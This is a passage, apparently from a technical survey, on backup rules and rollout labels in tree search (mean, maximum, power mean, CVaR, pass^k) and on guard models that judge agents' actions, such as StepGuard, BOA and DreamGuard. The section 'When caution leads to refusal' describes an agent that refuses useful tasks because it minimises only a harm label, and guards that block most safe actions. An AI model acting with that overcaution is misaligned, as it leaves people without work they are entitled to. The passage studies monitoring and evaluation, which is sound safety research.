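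| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.02 | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.39 |

With 128 simulations, the maximum was 37 points too high on a board with 81 points. The mean was more accurate than the maximum up to about 33,000 simulations and less accurate from about 66,000. The mean's average error grew at first, reaching −5.84 at 512 simulations, probably because the search found good moves before it had spent most of its visits on them.

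Coulom also tried using the value of the most visited move, which he called the robust maximum. It was little better than the plain maximum at first, with an average error of +35.30 at 128 simulations, because the most visited move is usually also the one with the highest estimate.

The mixture in the table combines the node's mean with the value of a leading move, usually the best or the most visited one. On a 9 × 9 board, a leading move with n visits has a weight of n/(n + 162), and the mean has the remaining weight. A move with 40 visits has a weight of 0.20, and one with 1,000 visits has a weight of 0.86. Above 1,296 simulations, the constant 162 grows in proportion to the number of simulations, so the weight never exceeds 8/9. By then the mean is close to the value of the best move.

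These results are biased towards the mixture, because Coulom used it to compute the reference values and tuned it to predict them. The evidence that the mean is too low and the maximum too high is stronger, because it agrees with the theory and the two errors have opposite signs at nearly every number of simulations.

### The power mean

Coulom's rule contains constants chosen for Go. Dam and colleagues propose a more general rule with one adjustable exponent, m. If next step i has value Qᵢ and nᵢ of the node's N visits, the node's value is

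V = [(n₁/N)Q₁^m + (n₂/N)Q₂^m + …]^(1/m).

With m = 1, V is the ordinary mean weighted by visits. V approaches the maximum as m grows and the minimum as m goes to minus infinity. The formula requires positive values, so rewards that can be negative need rescaling first.

Suppose a node has 100 visits and three next steps. Step A has 70 visits and a value of 0.6, step B has 20 visits and a value of 0.3, and step C has 10 visits and a value of 0.9.

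| Rule | Value of the node |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 |
| Mean (m = 1) | 0.57 |
| Coulom's mixture, with the constants for 9 × 9 Go | 0.58 |
| Power mean, m = 2 | 0.59 |
| Power mean, m = 10 | 0.72 |
| Power mean, m = 100 | 0.88 |
| Maximum | 0.90 |

Step C looks best, but its value is based on only ten visits. For large m, the node's value is about 0.9 × (10/100)^(1/m), so C's small share of the visits reduces its influence. The plain maximum does not weight steps by their visits.

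The same formula can produce a label from rollouts. If a fraction a of the rollouts succeed, the power mean of the results is a^(1/m). One success in eight gives 0.125 with m = 1, 0.5 with m = 3 and a value close to 1 when m is very large. The exponent m therefore sets where the label falls between the average and the best case, as η does in the entropy-regularised label. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) derives power-mean backups and a group of entropy-based backups from one mathematical family.

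For any finite m of at least 1, Dam and colleagues prove that the search converges to the best decision as the number of simulations, n, increases. Their upper bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly as (ln n / n)^(1/m). After a million simulations this factor is 0.00001 for m = 1 but 0.33 for m = 10, so the guarantee is very weak when m is large. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

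In three of their test problems, an intermediate exponent did better than both extremes:

| Problem and number of simulations | Mean | Power mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, success rate, 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 (m = 2.2) | 0.69 |
| Copying text with 200 possible actions, reward out of 40, 8,192 | 24.5 | 36.0 (m = 3) | 27.9 |
| PocMan, reward, 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 (m = 10) | 15.0 |

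PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby squares. As the number of simulations increased from 1,024 to 65,536, the reward with the power mean (exponent m = 10) rose from 29.1 to 53.3, while the rewards with the mean and the maximum barely changed. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the power mean, because Dam and colleagues tuned its exponent by raising it until performance began to fall, and the other two rules have no exponent.

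### Many good paths or only a few

The best rule also depends on how common success is. Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested this on a 9 × 9 grid. An agent earned 100 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point for every other move. Moves went in the intended direction 92.5% of the time. The researchers then added cells that ended the attempt with no reward.

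Their backup passes upward a blend of two quantities. A weight λ applies to the simulation's own result, and 1 − λ applies to the value of the best next action. Setting λ = 1 gives the mean and λ = 0 gives the maximum over actions. These were the average rewards:

| Added cells that end the attempt | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (λ = 1) | 90.4 | 11.3 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Blend (λ = 0.4) | 88.7 | 85.1 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
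| Maximum (λ = 0) | 84.5 | 79.8 | 67.0 | 31.8 |

With no such cells, many paths led to the goal and the mean did best. With only three, the mean nearly always failed, because the many failed simulations outweighed the few good paths. The experiment puts the mean at a disadvantage, since the search tried all actions equally often instead of favouring good ones. The mean then measures how well an agent does when it moves at random, and more simulations don't bring it closer to the maximum.

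But favouring good actions did not always solve the problem. In Elevators, one of twelve planning problems in the same study, the mean performed no better with UCT selection than with equal selection. Backing up the maximum instead of the mean raised the average reward from −109.7 to −84.0. The best λ ranged from 0 to 1 across the twelve problems.

### Choice, chance and an opponent

Many of these cases follow from the principle of taking the maximum over what the system chooses, the average over chance and the minimum over what an opponent chooses. Dam and colleagues follow the first two parts of this principle by using the power mean across actions and an ordinary average across the states that an action can lead to.

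Suppose a system has two options. The first is to toss a fair coin and succeed on heads. The second leads to ten branches, exactly one of which is sure to succeed, and the system can examine all ten before choosing.

| Backup rule | Coin | Ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| Average everywhere | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Minimum everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum over choices, average over chance | 0.5 | 1 |

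Only the last rule gives the right values. Averaging everywhere gives the coin five times the value of an option that guarantees success. Taking the maximum everywhere treats heads as something the system can choose, and the same error causes some sequence models to attribute lucky outcomes to skill. If an opponent picked the branch, the second option would be worth 0.

Best-case labels from rollouts don't solve this problem. If the completer picks among the ten branches at random, eight rollouts find the good one 57% of the time, while eight coin tosses include at least one head 99.6% of the time. So the coin gets the higher expected label, even though a tree that tries each branch once finds the good branch and can return to it.

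The maximum also assumes that the system can recognise the good branch. If all ten look the same before the decision and no search can test them first, the second option is worth only 0.1. A branch point counts as a choice only to the extent that the system has the information to choose well.

A language model's random sampling can count as choice or as chance, depending on whether the system keeps the full result. If a search generates a complete proof and a checker accepts it, the system can submit exactly that proof, so the maximum is the right rule. If the system instead keeps only the first half of the proof and samples a new ending, success depends on chance again, so the average is the right rule.

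### What exact labels make possible

This section assumes perfect labels, though real ones contain errors, to show what a search could do with each kind. It also assumes that the system chooses every step, that each step has only one possible result, and that every solution ends within T steps.

**Exact best-case labels prevent dead ends.** If an unfinished prefix has the label 1, at least one continuation succeeds. Adding the first step of that continuation gives a longer prefix that also has the label 1, because the rest of the continuation still succeeds. The search can therefore always find a next step with the label 1. After at most T steps, without backtracking, it reaches a finished solution with the label 1, which must be a success.

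The proof fails if chance decides some of the steps. A prefix that ends just before a coin toss has the label 1 if heads would lead to success, but the search can't choose heads. The proof also needs the limit on length, because without it a search could move forever among prefixes from which success is still possible. Even with the limit, a language model could write nonsense until the last point at which a correct solution still fits.

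**Exact average labels allow sampling from the successes.** Let p(s) be the success probability from prefix s and π(a|s) the probability that the model writes step a next. At each prefix, choose step a with probability

π(a|s) × p(sa) / p(s),

where sa is the prefix with the step added. These probabilities sum to 1, because p(s) is the average of p(sa) over the model's next steps. To find the probability of a whole solution, multiply the probabilities of its steps. Every intermediate p appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so all of them cancel. What remains is

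(the model's original probability of the solution) × (1 if it succeeds, otherwise 0) / p(start).

This is the probability of the solution given that the model succeeds. Every sample is therefore a success, and each successful solution appears in the same proportion as it does among the model's successes.

Best-case labels don't contain enough information to sample successful solutions in the proportions the model produces them. Suppose the model writes step A or step B with equal probability, and its success probability is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Nine in ten successful solutions begin with A. But the exact best-case label is 1 after both steps, so a search that uses only these labels and keeps the model's own proportions begins with A half of the time.

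Exact average labels can also prevent dead ends. The highest p(sa) among the next steps is at least as large as their average, p(s). A search that always takes the step with the highest p therefore never lowers its success probability and must end in success. In practice, it is hard to tell a very small p from zero, and best-case labels may make this easier.

### Proofs that need every part to succeed

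Theorem proving combines the maximum and the minimum. In a proof language such as Lean, a command called a tactic replaces a goal with zero or more subgoals. The prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must prove every subgoal that the tactic creates. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a proof search as a maximum over tactics and a minimum over subgoals.

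For goals that are still open, their system multiplies the estimated values of the subgoals. If three subgoals each have a 0.8 chance of being proved, the minimum is 0.8, but the chance of proving all three is 0.51 if they are independent. If a proved subgoal counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, this product is the expected value of the minimum result. Independence is a simplification, since subgoals that tend to be provable together have a higher joint chance than the product. The value of each tactic is the mean of these products over the simulations that used it.

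The system also trains a critic, a model that estimates whether the system can prove a goal. The critic's training target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for one where every tactic the system tried has failed. For a goal still open after enough visits, the target is the search's own estimate. Lample and colleagues compared this method with "hard" targets, which are 0 for every unsolved goal.

| Test | Search estimates for open goals | Hard targets | No critic |
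|---|---|---|---|
| Equations, 160 identities | 78.1% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Metamath, validation theorems | 68.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Metamath, test theorems | 57.4% | 57.4% | 52.2% |

Hard targets are best-case labels from a limited search, and Lample and colleagues call them too pessimistic. A goal that the system hasn't yet proved gets the same label as one it can't prove. Such false negatives are common here because hard proofs take many attempts. But hard targets did much worse than search estimates only on Equations, where they led to 24 fewer proofs. On Metamath, they worked nearly as well.

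Optimistic search is safe in this setting because a proof either passes the final check or doesn't, but the check has to be strict. Tactics in Lean sometimes produce incorrect proofs, so Lample and colleagues ran Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs, after every tactic.

A best-case label also doesn't show how far a node is from a finished proof. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *HUNYUANPROVER*, trained one evaluator on labels of +1 for nodes that led to a finished proof and −1 for the others. They trained a second, the distance critic, to predict the number of remaining steps. Since exact numbers are hard to predict, it first predicts which half of the range contains the number, then which quarter, and so on. With a range of 1 to 8, it would reach 6 by choosing 5–8, then 5–6, then 6. The search compares two nodes by the coarse predictions first.

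On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, a set of formal competition problems, the distance critic raised the share of problems proved to 68.44%, from 64.75% with a baseline that used the prover's own confidence in each tactic. This is a gain of nine problems. An earlier version of the prover solved 65.57% with the distance critic and 66.39% with the evaluator trained on best-case labels. Those two runs also used different search algorithms, so the comparison does not show which label is better.

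### Finding the shortest successful branch

Distance also matters in solving equations between strings of letters, such as XbY = bXXZ, where b is a letter and X, Y and Z are unknown strings. *Guiding Word Equation Solving using Graph Neural Networks (Extended Technical Report)* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver, DragonLi, that splits this equation into two cases, one where X is empty and one where X begins with b. A node is satisfiable if at least one of its cases is, so satisfiability is an exact best-case label.

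A solver that always follows satisfiable cases may still never finish. If X is empty, the solver finds a solution within three steps. If X begins with b, a solution still exists, but the solver can keep assuming that the rest of X begins with b again. Every equation on this path has a solution, so the exact best-case label is 1 at every node, but the path never ends. The limit of T steps rules out this failure in the proof about dead ends.

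Abdulla and colleagues therefore give the training label 1 only to the satisfiable case with the smallest tree of further cases below it. On one set of 1,000 problems, a neural network trained on these labels solved 71 satisfiable equations, compared with 33 for a fixed order of cases and 41 for a random order. The network made almost no difference to the number of satisfiable problems solved on the other three sets.

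The network did not help with unsatisfiable equations. To show that an equation has no solution, the solver must reject every case, so the order in which it tries them doesn't matter. On one set, using the network reduced the number of unsatisfiable problems solved from 79 to 65, probably because running it takes time.

### Searching for a single best result

Some systems look for the best solution they can find, not just a correct one. AlphaTensor, from *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), searches for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It represents the task as a table of numbers and subtracts a simple pattern at each move. If it reaches a table of zeros, the moves form a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

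AlphaTensor predicts a distribution of final scores from each position. At the bottom of the search tree, it uses the average of the predictions above the 75th percentile instead of the overall mean. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by noting that moves are deterministic and that they mainly want the best sequence. Suppose position A always needs 49 more moves, while position B needs 47 in a quarter of cases and 60 in the rest. A has the better mean, at 49 moves against 56.75, but B is better in its best quarter of cases, at 47 against 49. Finding a 47-move sequence once is enough, because the sequence is an algorithm that anyone can reuse.

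AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2 with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. Later work has improved on several of its other results.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the same idea to training. Their method, TTT-Discover, continues to train a language model while it works on one problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning would raise the model's average reward, but here a low average is acceptable if one solution beats the existing record. The training objective is

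ln[mean of e^(βR)],

where R is the reward of a solution and β sets the optimism. This is the formula for the entropy-regularised label without the division by η. With β = 10, a solution with a reward of 0.9 has 55 times the influence of one with 0.5. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small one makes late improvements hard to notice, so the method adjusts β for each starting point.

TTT-Discover also uses the maximum to decide which earlier solution to build on. Suppose the solutions derived from one starting point have rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and those from another have 0, 0 and 0.9. The first starting point has the higher mean, 0.5 compared with 0.3, but the method gives the second a higher value, 0.9 compared with 0.5. It also adds a bonus for starting points it has rarely used, which keeps the search from concentrating on a few early successes.

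With 25,600 attempts per problem, the method produced a program for a graphics processor that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 microseconds for the best human entry in a competition and 5,352 microseconds for the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. The method also improved the known bound on a problem by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876 (lower is better). The comparison with independent attempts shows the combined benefit of training and building on earlier solutions, but not how much of that benefit comes from using the maximum.

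The highest reward is also more trustworthy for the Erdős problem than for running time, because a program can recompute the Erdős bound exactly, so selection can't inflate it. Measured running times vary slightly, so the program that measures fastest out of thousands tends to look faster than it is (the optimizer's curse) unless someone times it again.

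## Chance, irreversible harm and worst-case labels

AlphaTensor needs to find a good algorithm only once, but a car turning across traffic gets a single attempt, and the result depends partly on what other drivers do. If one of eight simulated turns succeeds, the best-case label is 1, even if the other seven end in crashes. That label is misleading because the driver can't choose which outcome occurs or try again after a crash.

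### Models that count on good luck

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) identifies this error in two methods that learn to act from recorded runs, much as a language model learns from text. The Decision Transformer takes a desired return (total reward) as input and predicts the action most likely to lead to it. The Trajectory Transformer predicts whole sequences of actions, states and rewards, and a beam search keeps the sequences with the highest predicted return.

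In one example, action 1 returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, and action 2 returns 6 or 4 with equal probability, so the averages are 0 and 5. Users of the Decision Transformer often ask for the highest return in the data, which is 10 here. Only action 1 can produce it, so the model chooses action 1 despite its lower average. The Trajectory Transformer's beam search also chooses action 1, because it finds the sequence in which that action leads to 10, as if the result could be selected along with the action.

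Taking the best of several rollouts causes the same mistake. The expected best result of K rollouts is 10 − 20 × 0.5^K for action 1 and 6 − 2 × 0.5^K for action 2. With two rollouts these are 5 and 5.5, so action 2 still ranks first. With three they are 7.5 and 5.75, and action 1, the gamble, ranks first from then on.

Villaflor and colleagues' method, SPLT, trains one model of the car's own behaviour and a separate model of the world. Each model has a code with at most 16 values. A value of the first code might stand for following closely or keeping a distance, and a value of the second for an oncoming car that turns or drives straight on. The planner predicts the return Rᵢⱼ for every behaviour i and every future j, at most 256 combinations, and selects

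max over i of min over j of Rᵢⱼ.

The planner carries out the first action and then plans again. In the two-action example, the lowest returns are −10 and 4, so this rule selects action 2. The rule treats traffic as an opponent, although traffic's behaviour is mostly due to chance, and it protects only against futures that the world model generates.

In the first test, a simulated car follows another for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car brakes hard at the last moment, and half the time it speeds away. The follower can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

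| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recorded drivers | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded driver | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, desired return tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
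| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest return as its target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. A lower target prevented the crashes but made the car too cautious when the road was clear.

The evidence from more realistic driving is weaker. Villaflor and colleagues trained the methods in one simulated town and tested them in another. SPLT succeeded on 96.3% of runs, imitation on 95.3%, the Decision Transformer with the highest target on 92.0% and the Trajectory Transformer on 89.0%. But a conservative form of Q-learning, which doesn't plan for the worst case, did best at 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, SPLT had 1.9 collisions per kilometre and the Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7, with large variation between training runs. The results on those routes don't show that the Decision Transformer's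 optimism caused more collisions.

### Imitating runs that succeeded

Runs can also reach a modest target by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. If the recorded agent chose between them at random, a third of the runs that returned 1 used the gamble. A model that imitates those runs will gamble a third of the time, for an average return of −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the runs it imitates never include a failed gamble.

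Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about chance events. Their method, ESPER, groups the runs so that a run's group doesn't help to predict those events. It then labels each run with its group's average return instead of the run's own return, which may be due to luck. On a scale where 1 is the best possible, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling example, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the return of single runs scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

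In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that imitating a policy's successful runs never lowers the probability of success. The imitating policy favours actions that raise the chance of success, using the same formula that turns exact average labels into samples of successful solutions. It can still fail when outcomes depend on chance, because it copies the actions of successful runs but can't reproduce the chance events that helped them. The gain can also be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

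The guarantee depends on whether the definition of success matches the real aim. In Villaflor and colleagues' example, an agent that picks actions at random gets an average return of 2.5. Imitating only its runs with a return above 0 raises the average to 3.33, but imitating only those with a return above 6 makes the agent gamble every time and lowers the average to 0. Russo found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 actions. Raising the threshold improved the policy at first, then made it favour volatile actions, and finally made it worse than the original.

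### Harm as a second outcome

Some failures cost only time, while others do lasting damage. Suppose step A succeeds 90% of the time, does irreversible damage 5% of the time and fails harmlessly in the remaining 5%. Step B succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. With eight rollouts, the expected labels are:

| Label | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one rollout succeeded (best case) | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
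| Share of rollouts that succeeded (average) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| All rollouts succeeded (worst case) | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Share of rollouts that did damage | 0.05 | 0 |
| At least one rollout did damage | 0.34 | 0 |

A and B have the same best-case label, and A has the higher average label. A also has the higher worst-case success label, because a harmless failure counts the same as a disaster. B does better only on the two damage labels.

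If each of K rollouts has probability q of doing damage, the label "at least one rollout did damage" has an expected value of 1 − (1 − q)^K. This is the best-case formula with damage in place of success. Adding rollouts raises the expected value of both labels, which makes the success label more optimistic and the damage label more cautious.

Which step is better depends on how bad the damage is. If a success is worth 1 and damage is worth −c, step A is worth 0.9 − 0.05c and step B is worth 0.7, so A is better only when c is below 4. Being able to retry after a harmless failure favours B. A second try raises B's total success probability to 91%, more than A achieves with one try. It would raise A's to 94.5%, but would also raise A's chance of damage to 5.25%.

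### Low quantiles and tail averages

A developer who uses a numerical return R instead of separate labels can choose how much weight to give bad results. If success is worth 10, harmless failure 0 and damage −30, Step A returns −30 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.90.

- The *worst-case value* is the lowest possible return, here −30. Over a batch of rollouts, the worst-case label is the lowest return observed.
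- The *α-quantile*, q_α, is the smallest number x for which P(R ≤ x) is at least α. For step A, the 5% quantile is −30 and the 10% quantile is 0.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst share α of cases, or (1/α) times the integral of q_u from u = 0 to α. For step A at the 10% level, it is (0.05 × −30 + 0.05 × 0)/0.10 = −15.

| Measure | Step A | Step B |
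|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5 | 7 |
| CVaR at 50% | 5 | 4 |
| CVaR at 20% | −2.5 | 0 |
| CVaR at 10% | −15 | 0 |
| 10% quantile | 0 | 0 |
| 5% quantile | −30 | 0 |
| Worst case | −30 | 0 |

The 10% quantile does not reflect the damage, and it would be the same if the damage were 3,000 instead of 30. CVaR reflects how likely the damage is and how bad it is. It equals the mean at α = 100% and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. In this example, A has the higher CVaR when α is above 25%, and B does when α is below 25%.

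These measures are hard to estimate from a small batch of rollouts. The usual estimate of CVaR averages the lowest share α of the results, but 10% of eight rollouts is less than one rollout, so the estimate is just the lowest result. For step A, the lowest of eight returns is −30 in 34% of batches, 0 in 23% and 10 in 43%, which averages −5.8. The true CVaR is −15, so the estimate is too high by 9.2 on average.

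### Tail risk in a search tree

A tree that averages over chance can compute its averages one node at a time, from the leaves up. Applying CVaR, the mean of the worst outcomes, at every node can give the wrong answer, because a bad result in one branch may not be among the worst results overall. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of a good start worth 100 and otherwise returns 0. After a good start, the agent can take a gamble that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1. The gamble's 10% CVaR is −20, so applying CVaR at that node rejects it. But a lost gamble still leaves the agent with 80, so the worst 10% of all runs return 0 with or without the gamble, and taking it raises the mean by 3.5.

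A search can measure the risk of the whole run by adding the return so far, the rewards along the branch and a sampled later return, then computing CVaR from many such totals. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses CVaR in its rule for selecting the next step in the tree. A second version corrects for the small number of samples by also considering distributions close to the observed one. Both versions reduced risk and cost in the experiments, and the corrected version did best.

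The *entropic risk measure* is easier to compute in a tree. It has the same form as the earlier formula that gives failures extra weight:

−(1/β) ln[mean of e^(−βR)],

where a larger β gives low returns more weight. With β = 0.1, it is −3.3 for step A and 5.8 for step B. When the return is a sum of rewards, a tree can compute this measure node by node, because the exponential of a sum is a product. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the measure to objectives that depend on how often an agent visits each state, and proves that tree search can solve these problems to any desired accuracy.

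### How few rollouts miss rare failures

If damage occurs with probability q, the chance that K independent rollouts all miss it is (1 − q)^K.

| Chance of damage, q | Missed by 8 rollouts | Missed by 64 rollouts | Rollouts needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 2,995 |

Eight rollouts without damage are therefore weak evidence of safety, since the 95% upper confidence limit on q is still 31%. A trained evaluator can estimate q more accurately than a single batch allows, because it learns from many similar steps. Eight rollouts from each of 10,000 steps like A would include about 4,000 cases of damage, even though two-thirds of the steps would have none. But the evaluator can learn the 5% risk only if it can distinguish these steps from safer ones.

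Evaluators can also search for rare harm directly. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOA, which expands a tree of an agent's possible outputs four tokens at a time. BOA first explores many different openings, then concentrates on branches that look unsafe, including unlikely ones. It ignores continuations below a chosen likelihood and scores the agent's safety as the share of the remaining probability that leads to safe behaviour. In tests on 72 prompts with four models, BOA found unsafe behaviour that ordinary sampling had missed.

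The harmful runs that BOA finds are solid evidence, but its scores need more careful interpretation. Their definition weights each run by its probability, whereas the experiments report the share of explored runs that a judge model labels safe. A search that favours unsafe branches can make that share lower than the agent's actual chance of behaving safely. BOA also treats the environment's responses as fixed, so it doesn't measure harm that depends on chance outside the model.

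### When caution leads to refusal

With enough rollouts, a strict harm label flags almost every useful action. If an action does damage 0.1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 rollouts include at least one case of damage. Refusing the task does no damage in any rollout, so an agent that minimises this label alone will refuse. The agent also needs a measure of success. For example, it could maximise the success rate among actions with a chance of damage below 1%. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which lets agents quit risky tasks, scores safety and helpfulness separately for this reason.

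In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) compared cautious and lenient harm labels. Their model, StreamGuard, reads a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it and predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful. For each prefix in the training data, they sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four language models, and a judge model scored every continuation for harm. They trained separate versions of StreamGuard on each prefix's mean, highest or lowest score.

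| Label for the prefix | Harmful answers stopped in time | Harmful answers missed entirely | False alarms on harmless answers | F1 on complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Highest harm | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Lowest harm | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

The highest score is the cautious label here, and as the theory predicts, it produced fewer misses and more false alarms. The harmless answers in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use. The mean gave the best overall F1, but the better choice for a particular product depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

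Guards for agents show much larger imbalances. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, measured how often existing models correctly classified safe and unsafe actions:

| Model | Correct on safe actions | Correct on unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98.9% | 22.2% |

An agent under the first guard could do very little. Even a much lower error rate becomes a problem in long tasks. If a guard wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, a harmless task with 20 actions has only a 36% chance of finishing without an interruption.

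### Requiring every trial to succeed

Developers also use the worst-case idea to test finished agents. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The familiar pass@k requires only one success. If c of n recorded trials succeed, the unbiased estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

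where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The first formula gives the share of all groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass@8 is 100% and its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets the second figure as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%, if the true success rate were 80%. The pass^8 estimate is correct on average over many evaluations but very noisy when the number of trials is close to eight. Nine successes would have given an estimate of 20%, and seven would have given zero.

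*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which would give 17% in this example. The resulting estimates vary less but are too high on average, because a lucky batch raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it. Published pass^k figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 50%, while one that solves each task half of the time has a pass^8 of 0.4%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical decisions, the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 26 of 48 tasks in one category at least once in three attempts, but only 15 in all three.

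Like the worst-case success label, pass^k doesn't distinguish harmless failures from damage, so step A would get 43% for eight trials and step B only 6%. Pass^k also depends on how success is defined. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a business task succeeds only if the final database contains exactly the required changes, so an agent that completes an order but also deletes a customer's record fails the trial.

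*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formulas require trials that don't affect one another. If an agent deletes a file in the first trial, the file will be missing in the second unless the tester restores it. Rollout labels also require independent trials, so developers need a simulator or a system they can reset. Without one, they can have people or models judge each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

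### Evaluators that judge an agent's next action

Some of these evaluators assess only whether an action helps with the task. *PRO-CUA* (2026), for example, trains computer-using agents by rewarding each proposed action with 1 if it is acceptable given the instruction and the history, and 0 if not. An agent can finish a task by harmful means, and this concern partly motivated *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark with more than 67,000 human labels on the steps of computer-using agents.

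StepGuard, the model that Zheng and colleagues trained, instead labels each proposed action "safe" or "unsafe". To produce training data, a language model simulates a run that contains one unsafe action, then writes two safe continuations from just before it, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finishes the task safely. All three runs share the same prefix, so StepGuard has to learn from the action. The training data also includes harmless runs that use the same tools, which keeps StepGuard from treating a tool as dangerous in itself.

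The first version of StepGuard was too strict, with 69.3% accuracy on safe actions and 91.1% on unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever class currently has lower accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78.4% on safe actions and fell to 86.4% on unsafe ones. On two benchmarks that test attempts to hijack an agent, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out malicious requests, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell more than on the other two benchmarks, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

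A series of harmless-looking actions can still end in damage. An agent might find a confidential file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two labels. The first is 1 if the action would cause harm immediately. The second, which indicates upcoming harm, is 1 at the first harmful action and e^(−(d−1)/ρ) d steps earlier, up to a maximum distance, where ρ controls how quickly the value falls with distance. With ρ = 2, the labels one, two and three steps before the harm are 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

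The warning label measures distance to harm in one recorded run, whereas a rollout label measures how often harm follows. A common, harmless action can therefore get a high warning label because it came just before an accident. DreamGuard's results vary accordingly across datasets. On SafetyDrift, the dataset it was trained on, it flagged 96.3% of unsafe test runs and 3.7% of safe ones. Both rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a very small test set. On AgentDojo, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. On a third benchmark, a version without the first stage of training flagged every unsafe run but also 92% of the safe ones.

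*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the evaluator describe a likely future before it judges the current prefix. GPT-5.5 labelled 75,180 training prefixes as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe and summarised what happened next. On LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks, the trained evaluator lowered the rate of unsafe outcomes from 84.2% to 7.5%. Without the forecasting task in training, the rate was 21.1%. With a summary of the true future it was 5.3%, so the forecasts were nearly as useful as knowing what would happen. But the evaluator predicts only one future per step, so it can miss harm that follows only occasionally.

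### Scoring whether an action can be undone

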